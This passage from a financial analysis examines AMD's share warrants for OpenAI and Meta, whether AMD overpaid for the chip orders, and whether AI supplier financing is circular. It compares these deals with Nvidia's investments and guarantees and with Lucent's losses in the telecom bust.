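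These figures assume an interest rate of 4%, volatility of 50% and a target price of $600. Before the OpenAI deal, with the stock at $165 and five years to go, each warrant share was worth 34% of the stock price under the formula. The last 26.7 million shares were then worth about $1.5 billion, or 15% of a $10 billion invoice. On 3 November 2026 the fraction was 67%, and the same shares were worth about $8.6 billion, or 86% of the invoice. The stock had roughly tripled, and the value of the tranche had risen almost sixfold. These figures are only illustrations, because AMD's actual price test is secret and the formula leaves out the other conditions.

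The value on the grant date is the fairer measure of the bargain AMD struck. If AMD had sold new shares in October 2025 and used the money for a cash rebate, nobody would count the later rise in those shares as part of the rebate. In theory, AMD could also have fixed the cost by buying 160 million of its own shares straight away, but they would have cost about $26 billion, and AMD had $7.2 billion in cash and short-term investments.

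The current value of the warrants matters more for future purchases, because OpenAI and Meta have each committed to only one gigawatt. If AMD's stock is at $484 and it charges $16.7 billion for another gigawatt, the customer's net cost would be about $3.8 billion after subtracting the value of the shares it receives. A customer might well buy on those terms even if it preferred Nvidia's chips.

AMD's other shareholders could lose money on such a sale. AMD's gross margin, the part of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was 54% in the third quarter of 2025. At that margin, $16.7 billion of chips would bring in $9 billion of gross profit, less than the $12.9 billion value of the shares. The margin on AI chips may be different, and the $484 share price presumably depends partly on investors expecting these orders. Even so, a rising share price can make the warrants too generous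 an incentive.

### Arguments against calling it a discount

The last tranche of the warrant is a discount even though AMD gives it only in good times. It requires a share price of $600, and it would be worth $16 billion if AMD had to issue it. The price target does make the warrant cheaper for AMD under the option formula. Defenders of the deals argue that at $600, anyone who owned AMD stock before the OpenAI deal would have more than tripled their money. According to Parameter, Ruben Roy, an analyst at the investment bank Stifel, called the structure investor-friendly for this kind of reason.

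Paying in shares also let AMD keep cash it needed for wafers, memory and packaging as it increased production. A $4.4 billion rebate on OpenAI's first gigawatt would have been nearly three times AMD's record free cash flow of $1.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025. The advantage is smaller than that comparison suggests, because a discount reduces what the customer pays on delivery, so AMD would not have needed the money in October 2025. AMD could also have raised it by selling shares. The cost of the shares has since roughly tripled, whereas a cash rebate would have had a known maximum.

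OpenAI and Meta pay the full invoice and may never receive any shares, because years later the stock may be too low or they may have missed an exercise condition. A sensible buyer would value the warrants well below the market price of the shares. However, the customers paid nothing for the warrants, and they decide whether to buy the chips, so the share price is the main risk outside their control. If they dislike that risk, AMD has to offer more shares to get the same order, which helps explain why the warrants are so large.

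The best argument for AMD is that the shares brought it an endorsement as well as two orders. The Reuters commentary called OpenAI's order "a seal of technological approval" that might encourage other buyers. When Timothy Arcuri, an analyst at UBS, asked about this a month after the deal, Su said that customers' interest had increased and that some were considering larger deployments. She credited the OpenAI deal as one of several factors, along with the public display of the Helios rack at an industry conference. If the endorsement brought in other orders, part of the shares' value was a marketing cost.

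But other buyers know that OpenAI got shares for choosing AMD, which should make its choice less persuasive. They may also ask for the same terms. Meta signed an almost identical deal within five months, and Arcuri asked on the February call whether Amazon or someone else would want one too. Su replied that only a handful of companies deploy chips at this scale, and told another analyst that she did not expect every MI450 customer to be this large. That would limit the problem to a few customers, but they include the ones AMD most wants. In AMD's later deal with Anthropic, AMD invests in the customer instead, according to Colliander.

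### How AMD's shares moved on the announcement days

AMD's stock rose as much as 37.7% on 6 October 2025 and closed at $203.71, up 23.7% (Sun, 2025, *AMD Stock Soars Almost 24% on Deal with OpenAI*). The company's market value rose by $63.4 billion, its largest one-day gain on record.

In his Bloomberg column *OpenAI Is Good at Deals*, Matt Levine (2025) noted that AMD had gained about $78 billion in market value by noon after the deal was announced. He imagined a negotiation in which OpenAI asks for six gigawatts of chips and AMD quotes a price of $78 billion. The joke is that the announcement alone had created enough value to pay for the chips. On this view, the shares are OpenAI's cut of a gain that its own name produced, which is slightly different from a discount.

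The closing prices give a rough idea of how big that cut was. Investors knew about the warrant, so the $63.4 billion gain already allowed for it. OpenAI's 160 million shares were worth $32.6 billion at the closing price, but the warrant's conditions made it worth less. If investors priced it sensibly, the deal created up to $96 billion of value and OpenAI got at most about a third.

AMD's stock rose less after the Meta deal. It had closed at $196.60 the day before, according to Khaleej Times, and rose more than 11% in early trading on 24 February 2026. Fortune reports that it finished nearly 9% higher, which would have added about $28 billion to AMD's market value. The AMD shares covered by Meta's warrant were worth about $34 billion at that closing price. By the same calculation, Meta could have received slightly more than half of the value the deal created.

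That comparison may be unfair to the Meta deal, because investors already expected AMD to find more large customers, and a stock price responds only to what investors did not expect. On the *Q4 2025 Advanced Micro Devices Inc Earnings Call*, held before the Meta announcement, Su said that AMD was in "active discussions" about other large multiyear deployments. The research firm Morningstar described the Meta deal as largely in line with its expectations.

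Neither move can show whether AMD could have got the same orders for 80 million shares each.

### Whether AMD paid too much

Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, challenged Su on the Meta deal. He estimated that AMD was giving away about $30 billion of stock in return for $30 billion to $35 billion of net income, which he called "an even swap". He asked why AMD needed to give up 10% of its equity if the product was so good.

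Su answered that the deal would raise earnings per share, and that Meta's engineers would also help AMD improve its future products. She and Arya can both be right about the numbers. AMD earned a record $2.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025, or about $10 billion a year at that rate. Meta's warrant would increase the share count by about 10%, so the deal raises earnings per share if it adds more than about $1 billion a year in profit. Arya's estimate, spread over five years, is $6 billion to $7 billion a year, well above that. But the new shares remain after the contract ends, and their owners are entitled to a share of all AMD's later profits. The deal can raise earnings per share for years and still cost shareholders as much as it brings in.

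Other critics said much the same about the OpenAI deal. An October 2025 article on Finviz described it as effectively a trade of GPUs for a minority stake and argued that AMD was paying a high price. *Nvidia CEO ‘surprised’ AMD offered 10% stake in OpenAI deal* (de Sa-Mota, 2025) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the deal "imaginative" and was surprised that AMD would give away 10% of the company. Huang runs AMD's main competitor, so he was unlikely to praise the deal.

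Several stock analysts were more positive. According to Parameter, Roy raised his price target for AMD from $190 to $240, and Tristan Gerra of the investment bank Baird raised his from $175 to $240. Gerra thought the OpenAI deal confirmed that the MI450 was competitive and could help AMD reach 20% of the market for AI GPUs. After the Meta deal, Morningstar raised its estimate of AMD's fair value from $270 to $300 a share, even after allowing for the warrants. Like the stock moves, these estimates compare AMD with the deals to AMD without them, so they don't rule out that AMD overpaid.

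Arcuri asked whether Meta would have bought the chips without the shares. Su said that AMD and the MI450 would have done well without the agreement, but that AMD wanted something "transformational". Bob O'Donnell's view was that demand for an alternative to Nvidia mattered more than the incentives. Both responses suggest that AMD could have sold many of the chips at full price.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let R be the invoice per gigawatt, m AMD's gross margin and s the value of the shares per gigawatt. If a customer would have bought a fraction f of the six gigawatts without a warrant, AMD breaks even on the warrant when

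f = 1 − s / (m × R)

Take OpenAI's deal at the share price just before it, with s at $4.4 billion, R at $16.7 billion and m at 54%. Then f is 51%, so the warrant was worth granting if OpenAI would otherwise have bought less than about three gigawatts. At an invoice of $10 billion, the limit falls to about one gigawatt, and at $25 billion it rises to four. (All three limits are somewhat too low, because the conditions made the shares worth less than $4.4 billion.)

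With the stock at $484 and an invoice of $16.7 billion, f is negative. The gross profit on OpenAI's orders would not cover the value of the shares, even if OpenAI would have bought nothing without them. To make up the difference, AMD would need OpenAI's endorsement to bring in orders from other customers.

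## Whether deals like these make AI demand circular

If OpenAI sells its AMD shares and spends the money on more AMD chips, AMD has helped pay for its own sales. This is circular financing, in which a supplier gives a customer money or shares and the customer buys the supplier's goods. According to Colliander, critics of the AI boom complain that the same companies are now each other's customers, suppliers and investors.

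The sales in such deals are usually real. AMD ships chips, and OpenAI runs models on them. But outsiders can't tell from AMD's revenue how much of it would remain if AMD stopped helping its customers financially.

### Three ways to fund a customer

A supplier can invest cash in its customer, as Nvidia did when it bought a stake in OpenAI. The supplier then owns shares that may rise in value, but it can lose the whole sum if the customer fails.

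A supplier can also lend to its customer or guarantee another lender's loan. A guarantee may cost the supplier nothing for years, then a large sum at once if the customer defaults. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom, another chip company, supplies computing equipment to Anthropic and has offered to lend it money for some of the payments.

A supplier can also give the customer shares in itself, as AMD did with the warrants. AMD pays no cash, and its existing shareholders bear the cost through dilution. That cost is highest when the customers buy the full amount and AMD's stock price is high, whereas a loan costs the supplier most when the customer fails.

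### How AMD shares could pay for AMD chips

Suppose each of OpenAI's six tranches contains 26.7 million shares and a gigawatt of chips costs $16.7 billion, one of the press estimates. OpenAI has to pay for the first gigawatt with money from investors, lenders or its own customers. Once it meets all the conditions for the first tranche, it can buy those shares for about $267,000. At the 23 November price of $453.46, it could sell them on the stock market for $12.1 billion, enough to cover 72% of the cost of the second gigawatt. The second gigawatt then counts towards the next tranche.

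The cash comes from the investors who buy the shares, not from AMD.

The shares can't cover the full cost of the six gigawatts. OpenAI would get the last tranche only after ordering the last gigawatt, too late to fund purchases under the agreement. Selling the other five tranches at the November price would raise about $60 billion, while the six gigawatts would cost $100 billion, excluding buildings.

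The amount also changes with AMD's share price. Colliander valued the two customers' 320 million shares at about $170 billion on 4 November, using a share price of around $540. By 24 November, Scott put them at about $145 billion, a drop of about $25 billion, which would have bought one and a half gigawatts of chips.

### How other AI supply deals compare

The table compares AMD's warrants with five other arrangements, as of late November 2026.

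| Arrangement | What the supplier gives | What the customer buys | Who loses if demand fails | Current state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD with OpenAI and Meta | Warrants for 320 million shares at one cent each | Up to 12 gigawatts of chips | AMD loses orders, but issues no shares for milestones the customers miss | First chips shipped, no shares vested by 26 September |
| Nvidia with OpenAI | A $30 billion investment and credit support for a data centre | Nvidia chips | Nvidia, as supplier, shareholder and guarantor | Credit support of $105 billion for an Ohio project |
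| Cerebras with OpenAI | Warrants | $20 billion commitment | Cerebras, through lost orders | Warrants granted |
| Marvell with Google | A warrant for 59 million shares at about $207 each | Custom chip development | Marvell, through lost orders | Warrant issued in August |
| AMD with Anthropic | Up to $5 billion in cash, for shares | Up to two gigawatts of chips | AMD, as supplier and shareholder | AMD has paid $2.5 billion |
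| AMD with Meta | $1 billion in cash, for shares | No new order, but Meta is already a large customer | AMD, as supplier and shareholder | AMD pledged the money on 27 October |

Nvidia's support for OpenAI is by far the largest, and it has changed several times. A letter of intent for a $100 billion investment became a $30 billion stake in early 2026, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). In July, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Nvidia might also guarantee $250 billion of financing for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio. Nvidia cut the figure to less than $120 billion in August, according to *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* (Dina, 2026). The same article describes a separate plan in which Nvidia would help arrange up to $350 billion to finance OpenAI's chip purchases, without guaranteeing it outright.

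*Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Nvidia's credit guarantees totalled $118 billion by November, including $105 billion for a data-centre project in Ohio. The location and amount suggest that this is the OpenAI project.

The closest match to AMD's warrants is OpenAI's deal with Cerebras, a maker of unusually large AI chips. Cerebras granted OpenAI warrants against a $20 billion commitment, according to Colliander.

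Marvell's warrant looks similar but is much less generous. Marvell, which designs custom chips, gave Google the right to buy 58.97 million shares for about $12.2 billion, according to Law360's *Google Gets $12.2B Option To Buy Stake In Chipmaker Marvell*. Google gains only if Marvell's stock is above the purchase price of about $207 a share. In return, Marvell gets work on inference chips, networking and memory technology, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Marvell gives Google option to buy US$12.2 billion stake* (2026). Google would pay roughly $12.2 billion for its shares, while OpenAI and Meta would pay $3.2 million for AMD shares worth $145 billion.

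### AMD's stakes in Anthropic and Meta

Under its July 2026 agreement with Anthropic, AMD pays cash and receives the customer's shares, the reverse of the warrant deals. Anthropic plans to use up to two gigawatts of MI450-series chips and to start deploying the first gigawatt in the first half of 2027. AMD also agreed to use Anthropic's Claude models widely in its engineering and product teams, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *AMD, Anthropic'e 5 milyar dolara kadar yatırım taahhüdünde bulundu*, which makes it a customer of Anthropic as well as a supplier and shareholder.

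AMD's commitment to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic originally depended on progress in delivering and deploying AMD's chips, but AMD invested about half of it early, when Anthropic went public in November. Anthropic (2026) lists AMD among seven companies that bought a combined $26 billion of its shares at $83 each in a private sale alongside the public offering. AMD bought about $2.5 billion of them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists About $2.5 Billion AMD Stock Purchase* (2026). Zinner explains that this purchase counts dollar for dollar against the $5 billion, so AMD owes nothing more until the delivery and deployment milestones would have required it to invest more than $2.5 billion in total.

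Anthropic got the first half of AMD's $5 billion months before it was due to deploy its first gigawatt. But the amount is small for both sides. At $16.7 billion a gigawatt, two gigawatts would cost about $33 billion, and the full $5 billion would cover 15% of that.

AMD's purchase of Meta shares matters even less to Meta's ability to buy chips. AMD pledged $1 billion towards Meta's $35 billion share sale, and Nvidia pledged $3 billion (Dina, 2026, *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios racks start running*). In the common-stock part of the sale, investors asked for about five times as many shares as Meta offered, so Meta could easily have raised the money without either chipmaker. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, presented the investment as part of a partnership built on "years of deep technical collaboration" (Lilly, 2026, *AMD Bets $1 Billion On Meta*).

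### Why critics worry

The case against these deals has four premises:

- AI chip sales depend partly on the chipmakers' own support.
- A few customers place a large part of the orders.
- Orders raise the chipmakers' share prices, and high share prices help to pay for more orders.
- A fall in orders or share prices at one company therefore spreads to the others.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank warns that the growth of this financing is making stress in one area more likely to spread to another.

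Most of the Bank of England's concern is about debt. It estimates that AI-related bonds from the largest cloud and technology companies will exceed $305 billion this year, more than twice last year's total, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank puts those companies' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. These commitments, such as leases and guarantees, aren't listed as debt in a company's accounts, which makes it harder to judge whether the company could meet them.

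AMD's warrants don't add to this debt. They are better described as "circular," because the customers can sell their AMD shares to buy AMD's chips, and "opaque," because AMD has redacted the vesting schedules.

### Whether sales depend on the suppliers' support

There is little sign so far that OpenAI or Meta has used its AMD warrant to pay for chips. Neither has any warrant shares to sell yet, so both must have paid for their chips with other money. OpenAI also couldn't easily have borrowed against its warrant, because the contract restricts pledging it.

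The prospect of shares may still have led the customers to order more. O'Donnell thinks their wish for an alternative to Nvidia mattered more, which is convincing for the first gigawatt. That view is harder to judge for the later gigawatts, which the customers haven't committed to buy and may be able to help pay for by selling AMD shares.

AMD's cash support is also modest. It has committed at most $6 billion in total to Anthropic and Meta, while it expects revenue of about $17 billion in the fourth quarter alone.

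The argument that demand is circular is stronger for Nvidia. Osmonbekov reports that Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October, nearly 12 times as much as a year earlier. That is about $6.5 billion a month, compared with revenue of $38.6 billion a month in the latest quarter ($115.8 billion in total). If all the money invested had come back as chip orders, it would have paid for about a sixth of sales at that rate. The true share should be lower, since Nvidia also invests in companies that don't buy its chips. However, its guarantees can support additional sales without Nvidia spending any cash now.

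James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Fortune that a cynic could say Nvidia was generating its own demand. He called the company "double exposed", because a slump would reduce both its chip sales and the value of its investments. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that Nvidia examines a customer's strength and plans closely before it helps to finance a data centre. These checks should reduce the risk from a weak customer, but they offer little protection against an industry-wide fall in demand.

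### How few customers there are

AMD CEO Lisa Su named only five companies with Helios racks online. Two of them, Microsoft and Oracle, also rent computing power to OpenAI, so some of their demand for AMD's racks depends on OpenAI's ability to pay.

The agreements with OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic cover up to 14 gigawatts in total. At the pace planned for 2027, those three companies could account for all of AMD's deliveries for more than four years.

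AMD earned 36% of its third-quarter revenue outside data centres. But it expects data centres to bring in more than 80% of its revenue next year, according to Eastmoney, so it is becoming more dependent on AI customers.

The same customers also matter to several suppliers. OpenAI buys from AMD, Nvidia and Cerebras. Five of the seven companies in Anthropic's private share sale already sell it chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners, according to Zinner. If Anthropic got into trouble, those five could lose orders and the value of their investment at the same time.

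### Which customers can pay

Meta could pay for its AMD contract without selling any AMD shares. Its operations generated roughly $116 billion of cash in 2025, mostly from advertising. Estimates of the contract range from $60 billion to $100 billion over five years, or $12 billion to $20 billion a year.

Even so, Meta no longer pays for everything from its own cash flow. Its October share sale was part of a plan to raise up to $95 billion, and AMD's chips are only one of its AI expenses. Strong demand for the shares suggests Meta can raise outside money easily for now.

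OpenAI depends much more on outside money. Dina notes that it has no investment-grade credit rating, so lenders to the Ohio project wanted to rely on Nvidia's credit. In a post on X in November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he expected annualised revenue of more than $20 billion by the end of that year and that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. He argued that revenue would grow quickly enough and that having too little computing power was the greater risk. Those figures are a year old, but because OpenAI's commitments were so much larger than its revenue, $12 billion from a tranche of AMD shares could be important to it.

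Anthropic raised about $117 billion after fees from its share sales in November. Zinner reports that the company has roughly $900 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September. The new money covers that first year, but Anthropic will need a lot of revenue or further funding for the rest. AMD supplied only about 2% of the money investors paid in the share sales, but all seven companies in the private sale together supplied a significant share, about 22%.

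The worry about circular demand therefore applies much more to OpenAI than to Meta, even though AMD granted both the same number of shares.

### Whether share prices and orders support each other

AMD's stock rose by about $39 on the day it announced the OpenAI deal. OpenAI stood to receive 160 million shares, so its own order raised their market value by more than $6 billion. Marvell's stock rose more than 11% in early trading after it announced the Google deal. A higher stock price makes warrants more valuable, which gives the customer more money to buy chips and a stronger reason to order them.

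But investors don't welcome every kind of support. Nvidia's shares fell 5% after the first report of its $250 billion guarantee. It then reduced the guarantee to address investors' concerns about its exposure, according to the *Journal*. Investors seem to like new orders more than promises to pay a customer's debts. (Kisner thinks the market has rewarded Nvidia for its investments, so the evidence is mixed.)

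The effect can also work in reverse. If investors came to expect less revenue from AI, AMD's stock would probably fall, and OpenAI's warrant shares would be worth less or fail to vest. The warrants would then help OpenAI less at a time when it would probably find it harder to raise money elsewhere. OpenAI might order fewer chips as a result, which would push AMD's revenue and stock down further.

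The fall in share prices in November was a small test of whether such falls spread to other markets. Companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week, before prices partly recovered. AMD's stock fell 12% between the morning of 11 November and the close on 23 November, cutting the value of the customers' 320 million shares by about $20 billion. The Bank of England found that hedge funds had made some of the market moves worse, but that the effects on other markets were limited and the UK financial system had been resilient.

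This is only mildly reassuring, because companies order data-centre equipment long in advance, so a few bad weeks on the stock market need not affect their purchases. The Bank worries more that borrowers might struggle to meet their commitments if there were a more severe shock or if expected AI revenue were revised down.

### The telecoms boom and Lucent

Supplier financing has gone badly wrong before. In the late 1990s, new American telephone and internet companies were building networks they couldn't yet pay for, and equipment makers lent them money to buy equipment. Lucent, one of the largest makers, had promised its customers about $8 billion of credit by late 2000.

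One borrower was Winstar, which sold wireless broadband to businesses. In 1998 Lucent had agreed to finance up to $2 billion of Winstar's network. In the spring of 2001 Lucent refused to advance about $90 million more, and Winstar filed for bankruptcy within weeks. Lucent lost a customer and much of the money it had lent. Lucent's revenue, excluding businesses it had spun off, fell from about $29 billion in fiscal 2000 to about $12 billion in fiscal 2002.

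The crash happened mainly because telecoms companies had built far more capacity than anybody needed, and they would have cut their orders even without the loans. But the loans had made Lucent's earlier sales look healthier than they were, and they added bad debts to its losses when the orders stopped.

AMD's warrants can't cause bad debts. If OpenAI stopped after one gigawatt, AMD would have no loan to write off and would issue no shares for the milestones OpenAI had missed. It could still be left with unwanted chips, and with wafers and memory it had ordered in advance. Cisco, which made network equipment as Lucent did, wrote off about $2.2 billion of excess inventory in 2001. AMD has other risks that are closer to Lucent's, including its shares in Anthropic and its guarantees of data-centre leases for business partners.

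Nvidia's guarantees are a better match for Lucent's promises of credit. They total $118 billion, about a quarter of Nvidia's annual revenue at the latest quarterly rate, while Lucent's promises came to a little over a quarter of its revenue in 2000. But Nvidia is in a much stronger position. It spent $61.2 billion buying back its own shares in nine months, whereas Lucent was already short of cash when its customers began to fail.

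Demand also looks different today. Much of the fibre that telecoms companies laid in the dot-com boom carried no traffic for years, while AI companies are using the chips they get and AMD can't make enough of them. That is some evidence of real demand, although equipment makers had plenty of orders in early 2000 too. If AI companies turn out to have bought too much, their chips will lose value much faster than fibre did, because an AI chip may be out of date within a few years, while later internet companies could use the old cables cheaply for decades.
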